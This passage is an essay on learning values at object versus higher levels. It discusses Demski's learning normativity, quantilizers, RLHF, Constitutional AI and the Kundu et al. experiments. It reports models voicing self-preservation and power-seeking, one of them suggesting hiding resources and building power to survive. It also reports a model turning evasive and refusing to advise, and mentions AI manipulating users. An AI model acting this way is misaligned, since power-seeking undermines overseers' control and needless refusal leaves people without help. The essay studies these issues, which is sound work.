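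The other participant shared both hunches but wasn't convinced that there are fewer concepts at the higher level. There may only seem to be fewer because people are worse at telling them apart. It is often easier to predict the results of a particular action than of adopting a whole ethical system, and a lot of metaethics seems more confused than ethics. The first participant accepted all this and claimed only that if people could give good feedback at the higher level, there would be fewer concepts to learn there.

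### Counting the standards

We can partly answer whether there are fewer concepts by counting. Suppose we ask separately whether it is permissible to eat hens, pigs and dogs. Each question has two possible answers, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns of answers. A standard for judging these patterns specifies which of the eight are acceptable. Under "Treat pigs and dogs alike", for example, the acceptable patterns are the four in which pigs and dogs get the same answer. Since each pattern can be acceptable or not, independently of the others, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible standards.

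| Cases | Patterns of verdicts | Possible standards | Standards that say "treat these two alike" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 45 |

So the higher level has many more possibilities, and the next one up has even more. With three cases, there are 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible standards for judging standards.

This affects how many questions a machine needs answered. Identifying one of eight patterns takes three yes-or-no questions, one about each animal. Identifying one of 256 standards takes eight, one about each pattern. With ten cases, a pattern takes 10 questions and a standard takes 1,024. But if the machine is told in advance that the right standard has the form in the last column, it needs only two questions for three cases and six for ten. A standard therefore takes fewer questions to identify than a pattern only if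 the learner is biased toward simple standards.

With a preference for simplicity, somebody still has to choose among standards, because "treat pigs and dogs alike" is no simpler than "treat hens and dogs alike", and "treat pigs and dogs differently" is about as simple as either. Similarly, Armstrong and Mindermann found that simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite. A simple standard also gives the machine less information. If pigs and dogs must get the same answer, four patterns of answers remain, including the one that permits eating all three animals and the one that forbids eating any of them. The two friends could both accept the standard and still disagree about the hen.

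The case for going up a level is better when experience supplies the standard. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh illustrate this with overhypotheses, which are hypotheses about hypotheses. Someone draws a red marble from a bag and wonders whether the next will be red. If she has already emptied twenty other bags and each held marbles of a single colour, she can be nearly certain it will be. If each held a mixture, she can infer very little from one red marble. In the first case, her general belief about bags lets her learn as much from one marble as she would otherwise learn from a handful.

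But she formed that belief by looking at many marbles whose colours nobody disputed. Someone who wanted to learn a moral standard the same way would need many undisputed verdicts to start from.

### Treating no level as final

In *Normativity*, AI safety researcher Abram Demski (2020) suggests that designers of AI shouldn't have to choose a level at which learning stops. According to his research agenda, *Learning Normativity*, designers who write down human values will get them wrong, so they have the machine learn the values instead. They must then specify how it should learn, and will probably get that wrong too. They could have it learn how to learn, but then they have to specify how it should do that. Demski thinks each step gains something, because people can give useful feedback at every level, but each also leaves a new problem of the same kind. He proposes accepting fallible feedback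 at all levels and treating none of it as final.

His model for this is how children learn a language. They hear plenty of mistakes, so they can't just copy what people say. Their parents' corrections and the rules in grammar books are sometimes wrong. Linguists have tried for years to state a language's rules fully, without success. Yet nearly everyone learns to speak correctly, and people can often recognise their own mistakes after making them.

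Language learning is a good example of learning without a perfect teacher, but it may be an unusually favourable case. Agreement among nearly all native speakers is more or less what makes a usage correct. But the vegetarian doesn't think that eating hens would become right if nearly everyone did it.

Demski wants a machine to be able to learn from later evidence that earlier feedback was wrong. A person labelling a picture might say it is 90% likely to show a cat and 9% likely to show a dog, which lets the machine revise that judgement. Demski also wants the machine to reinterpret what people tell it. It might learn that somebody's feedback gets worse just before lunch, that "weird" sometimes means unusual and sometimes means bad, or that people who say they don't understand a proposal often mean they don't like it.

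People should also be able to criticise how the machine reached an answer, even when they can't fault the answer. This matters most when the machine manipulates people. If it has talked the meat-eater into wanting risotto, he will approve of the risotto, so his feedback on dinner won't reveal the problem. Someone who could follow the machine's reasoning might object to how it persuaded him.

Demski wants a single learner that accepts criticism of every part of itself, including the part that handles criticism. It would be easiest to have a second system supervise the learner, but *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* points out that nothing would then supervise the second system.

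Demski wants a level that oversees itself, so that adding another above it makes no difference. He compares this to ℵ₀ (aleph-zero), the number of whole numbers, because ℵ₀ + 1 is still ℵ₀. Turing's stage ω, by contrast, had stage ω + 1 above it. The comparison with ℵ₀ explains what Demski is looking for, but it doesn't show that such a level exists.

A commenter called Bunthut argued that any such system needs some formal rules to run on, which it can't revise, and that if it could revise everything, only the laws of physics would limit what it might come to believe. Demski replied that a programmable computer has fixed hardware but can run a huge variety of programs. He wanted something more structured than a bare computer and less rigid than Solomonoff induction, which can learn almost any hypothesis but can't learn to doubt its own rule for weighing evidence.

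That reply seems reasonable, but it concedes that something stays fixed, and here the fixed part, unlike a computer's circuits, may favour one of the friends. A machine that learns from people's feedback needs an initial rule about whose feedback to use and what counts as feedback. If a hen's struggling counts, the rule favours the vegetarian from the start.

Another commenter, adamShimi, asked how far up the levels the teaching has to go. Demski said people could stop teaching once the machine was uncertain about roughly the same things as they were, to roughly the same degree. He admitted that the meaning of this criterion depends on what it means for people to have particular philosophical tastes, which nobody can define.

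### A first attempt at building it

*Learning Normativity* includes a formal sketch to show that these demands aren't impossible to meet. It uses quantilizers, which are programs designed to limit how hard they optimise. An ordinary optimiser picks the plan that a scoring rule rates highest, which is dangerous if the rule badly overrates a few plans. A quantilizer starts with a source of fairly safe plans, such as things people ordinarily do, and picks at random from, say, the top-scoring tenth. If one in a thousand of the ordinary plans is disastrous, the chosen plan will be disastrous at most one time in a hundred, even if the scoring rule rates every disastrous plan highest.

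A quantilizer needs a scoring rule, a safe source of plans and a top-scoring fraction of those plans to pick from. Demski's machine learns all three by using further quantilizers, which need the same three things, and so on endlessly. The machine combines all the levels into one process to keep this manageable.

People would have to give this machine feedback, and the questions soon become strange. Nearly anyone can say whether a plan for dinner is good. At the next level, they have to say whether the scoring rule can be trusted on plans from a given source. Above that, they have to say whether the machine's method of learning about sources can be trusted on a given source of sources. Hardly anyone could answer this last question without tools for seeing what the machine is doing, and perhaps not even with them, so the first participant's doubt about feedback seems well founded here.

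A later version, *Recursive Quantilizers II*, arranges the candidate systems in a tree so that none evaluates itself. Another candidate, drawn independently, evaluates each one and has its own way of detecting mistakes. This should catch mistakes that only one of them makes, but it is less useful for mistakes that they all learned from the same people.

Demski thinks it is still very important for the machine to be benign from the start, because a badly disposed one could reinterpret people's feedback to suit itself. Dai relied on a similar hope about the starting point when he guessed that human philosophy was already in the right basin of attraction.

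### One principle instead of many

AI companies have tried simpler ways of training language models on either general standards or particular verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model and say which is better. A second model, called a preference model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. The language model therefore learns about good behaviour from thousands of particular judgements.

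Anthropic developed an alternative called Constitutional AI, in which another AI model makes many of the comparisons by consulting a written list of principles, the "constitution". *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) says that one of the main differences from RLHF is that there is a document people can read. Anyone can look up which values went into the system, whereas the values in thousands of human comparisons are only implicit.

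Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) then tested how short the document could be. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, they examined whether a model could learn good behaviour from little more than the instruction to do what is best for humanity. They worked at Anthropic with models that are now old, the largest with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

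They began with five specific traits that might be dangerous in a more capable system: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a tendency to seek risk, and insistence on having its own identity. They studied only language models' statements, without assuming that the models really desire anything.

1. A model writes a large number of questions designed to bring out a trait.
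2. Another model writes two answers to each question.
3. A "feedback model" reads the question, the two answers and a written principle, and gives a probability that each answer is the better one.
4. A preference model learns to score answers in line with these probabilities.
5. The researchers train a language model to produce answers that score well.

For comparison, Kundu and colleagues made one preference model with specific principles, four for each trait, and others with general ones. The "single principle" was a set of nine sentences with roughly the same meaning, and the feedback model received one of them at random each time. With one sentence, the model had to choose the answer that someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer. With another, it had to choose the answer that was less of a threat to humanity overall. The researchers say they chose the wording somewhat arbitrarily.

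The test of the preference models used nine sets of questions, most with 1,000 examples, each pairing a harmless answer with a risky one. A model that guessed would prefer the harmless answer about half the time. Models trained on general principles did nearly as well as those trained on specific ones on some traits, and slightly worse overall. They did worst on self-identity, preferring the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time. This isn't very surprising, since it is far from obvious that a chatbot harms humanity by claiming an identity.

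In one of these comparisons, a general preference model learned from the same questions and pairs of answers as the specific one, so only the principles differed. The questions are therefore unlikely to explain the small gap between the two models.

Kundu and colleagues also tested the models on more ordinary harm, using 500 pairs of answers for which four crowdworkers had independently agreed on the less harmful one. The largest general model predicted these verdicts better than an RLHF preference model trained on human feedback about helpfulness and harmlessness. In this test, training on a few general sentences worked better than training on a large collection of particular judgements, even for predicting particular judgements.

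### What the sentences relied on

Kundu and colleagues showed that designers can write much less when they use general principles, which is one sense of "easier". This doesn't show that the higher level is easier to learn, because the feedback model had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including many arguments about who behaved badly and why. The general principles were of little use against the nine traits until the preference model had 175 billion parameters, and the next smaller model, with 52 billion, did much worse. Smaller models did learn to recognise ordinary harm fairly well.

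A trained language model is a bit like a programming language designed to express the right account of someone's values in a single symbol. The instruction "best for humanity" can be short because the model's training data contains a great deal about what people think is good. The principle works by drawing on those object-level opinions, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could learn the general standard without them.

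The researchers also gave the feedback model a few worked examples of the task along with the principle. They had chosen the five traits of concern, and other models used these to generate more traits and write the 97,706 questions for the broader general model. That model was therefore trained on topics that somebody had already identified as important.

According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a model interprets a vague phrase like "good for humanity" in whatever way its training data suggests. This can favour the perspectives best represented in that data, and it is hard to predict which ones those will be. Kundu and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a very short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque AI model.

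The main attraction of a written constitution is that people can read it to learn how the model will behave, but they learn less from it when its principles are more general. The words "best for humanity" don't show a reader what the model takes them to mean. A reader can predict much more about the model's behavior from a longer principle, such as one against expressing a desire for power.

Even the words that people can read favor some moral views over others. All nine sentences mention humanity or human welfare, and one refers to what someone "only concerned with" human welfare would prefer. Like CEV, the sentences leave out hens, and here the word "human" is enough to exclude them.

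### Was the evasive model harmless?

Kundu and colleagues then trained three language models from the same starting point. The first learned from the general principles alone. The second learned from the general principles and from 97,706 human judgements of which answers were helpful. The third learned from the same helpfulness judgements, but with the usual, longer constitution about harm in place of the general principles.

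The researchers asked each model what it would do if others might take away something essential for its survival. In a typical answer, the model with the longer constitution suggested hiding the thing, making alliances and building up its own power. The model with general principles and helpfulness data answered that its role was to serve humanity, not to ensure its own survival. The model with general principles alone declined to discuss the matter and recommended asking a human expert.

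Both models trained on general principles expressed much less desire for power or survival on a set of 65 such questions. However, a preference model scored the results, and two other AIs had written the training questions and compared the answers. Crowdworkers provided a more independent check by talking to the models and choosing between their replies. They found the second model as helpful as the third and nearly as harmless, although nobody had trained it specifically to avoid ordinary harm.

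The model trained on general principles alone became steadily less helpful and eventually quite evasive. Its harmlessness rating from crowdworkers fell, because the researchers had told them, when comparing two harmless replies, to mark down evasive ones. The researchers also used an automatic score that didn't penalise evasion, based on how harmful people had rated earlier conversations on a scale from 0 to 4. On that score, the model was the most harmless of the three.

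Both measurements may be accurate. They differ because someone had to decide whether failing to answer a serious question, which might leave a person worse off, counts against the model. The general principle didn't settle this, since one could argue either that an AI that refuses to advise anybody is bad for humanity or that it is the safest kind of AI for humanity to have.

Something similar happened when the researchers asked whether the models would express opinions, such as that a country should welcome immigrants. Both models with general principles nearly always answered "No". In their longer answers, they declined to express a view on the grounds that humans should decide such questions, which suggests that "No" didn't mean they disagreed. Many people will approve of this, but the idea that an AI should keep quiet about politics isn't in any of the nine sentences. It is a contestable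 view about AI's role in public life, and the researchers discovered it only by asking about particular topics.

### Using judgements to choose principles

If a single principle leaves too much open, developers could use several and try to pick good ones. *C3AI* (2025) describes a statistical method for choosing them. It began with 185 principles from various sources and selected the 14 that were most informative, robust and important. In a separate test, it applied the method to 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution, using 300 conversations from a harmlessness dataset, and kept 15 of the principles to train a model.

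Even with a ready-made list of 58 principles, there are about 30 trillion ways to pick 15. The statistics used to narrow the choice are based on how the principles work on actual conversations, so particular cases help to select the general rules. Gödel and Maddy similarly thought mathematicians could justify axioms by their consequences.

The 15 surviving principles include "Harm Reduction", "Vital Freedoms", "Humanity First" and "Less Humanity Threat". Several seem to mean nearly the same thing, and four are about cultural sensitivity. A different collection of conversations might well have produced a different set. If none of the 300 conversations is about farming, a principle about animals is unlikely to prove informative, however important it may be.

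Using both principles and cases is probably wiser than relying on either alone, but the developer still has to decide which to give up when they conflict. A statistical method can only measure how often they conflict.

### Marking the reasoning as well as the verdict

Most of these tests measure only which answer a model gives or prefers. Suppose the meat-eater asks two models whether he may put chicken stock in the vegetarian's soup without telling her. Both answer that he shouldn't. One explains that she would object and that he would be deceiving her, and the other explains that chicken stock is too salty. The two models would score the same on a test of verdicts, but the second would probably approve of the plan if the stock were less salty.

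A test that marks the reasoning separately could distinguish them. *MoReBench* (2025) states this aim in its full title, which describes an evaluation of "procedural and pluralistic moral reasoning" that looks at more than outcomes. It is also a modest version of the feedback Demski wanted on how a machine reaches its answers.

Marking the reasoning requires a standard for good reasoning. This is easy to set for the soup, because hardly anyone thinks salt is the main objection, but much harder for the hen. A utilitarian examiner might take marks off a model that appeals to the hen's rights without asking how much she suffers. A defender of animal rights might take marks off one that starts by weighing her suffering against the pleasure of eating her. If the examiners accept both approaches, a model can get full marks for a good utilitarian argument and for a good argument against it. Those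 marks would be useful evidence of how well the model reasons, but they wouldn't help the friends decide what to eat.

Marking what a model writes also has a practical problem, because the explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its verdict. Similarly, an examiner would have given high marks to the men who explained a choice of photograph they hadn't made.

### Following a principle and having the right one

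The 500 harmlessness comparisons show that a model can apply a vague principle roughly as the crowdworkers would want. This is an achievement, and in 2023 it wasn't obvious that a model could do it. But it is very little evidence of whether the principle is correct. The researchers used only pairs on which all four crowdworkers agreed, so the comparisons leave out disputed cases, where people would most like to know who is right.

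The same training method would work if the researchers had written nine sentences about loyalty to an emperor. The feedback model was presumably trained on enough text about emperors to judge which of two answers was more loyal, and the other steps would be unchanged. The result would be a very loyal assistant, and four courtiers might agree about nearly all its answers, but neither fact would be evidence that people ought to obey the emperor.

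The two friends could do the same experiment with dinner by training one assistant to do what is best for humanity and another to do what is best for every creature that can suffer. Even if each assistant follows its principle perfectly, and the friends agree that it does, the vegetarian will want to use the second and her friend the first, for the same reasons they gave before the training.

Training could still help them find faults in a principle that show up only in its further consequences, as they did with the formal version of Gewirth's argument. A model that applies a principle reliably can work out its consequences in thousands of cases, far more than a person would have the patience for. Suppose the first assistant concludes that tormenting a stray dog isn't wrong so long as it upsets no human and makes no one crueller to other people. The meat-eater is fond of dogs and might decide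 that "best for humanity" wasn't quite what he meant. He would then have to change the principle to protect the dog, and the vegetarian would ask whether the new wording also protects hens.
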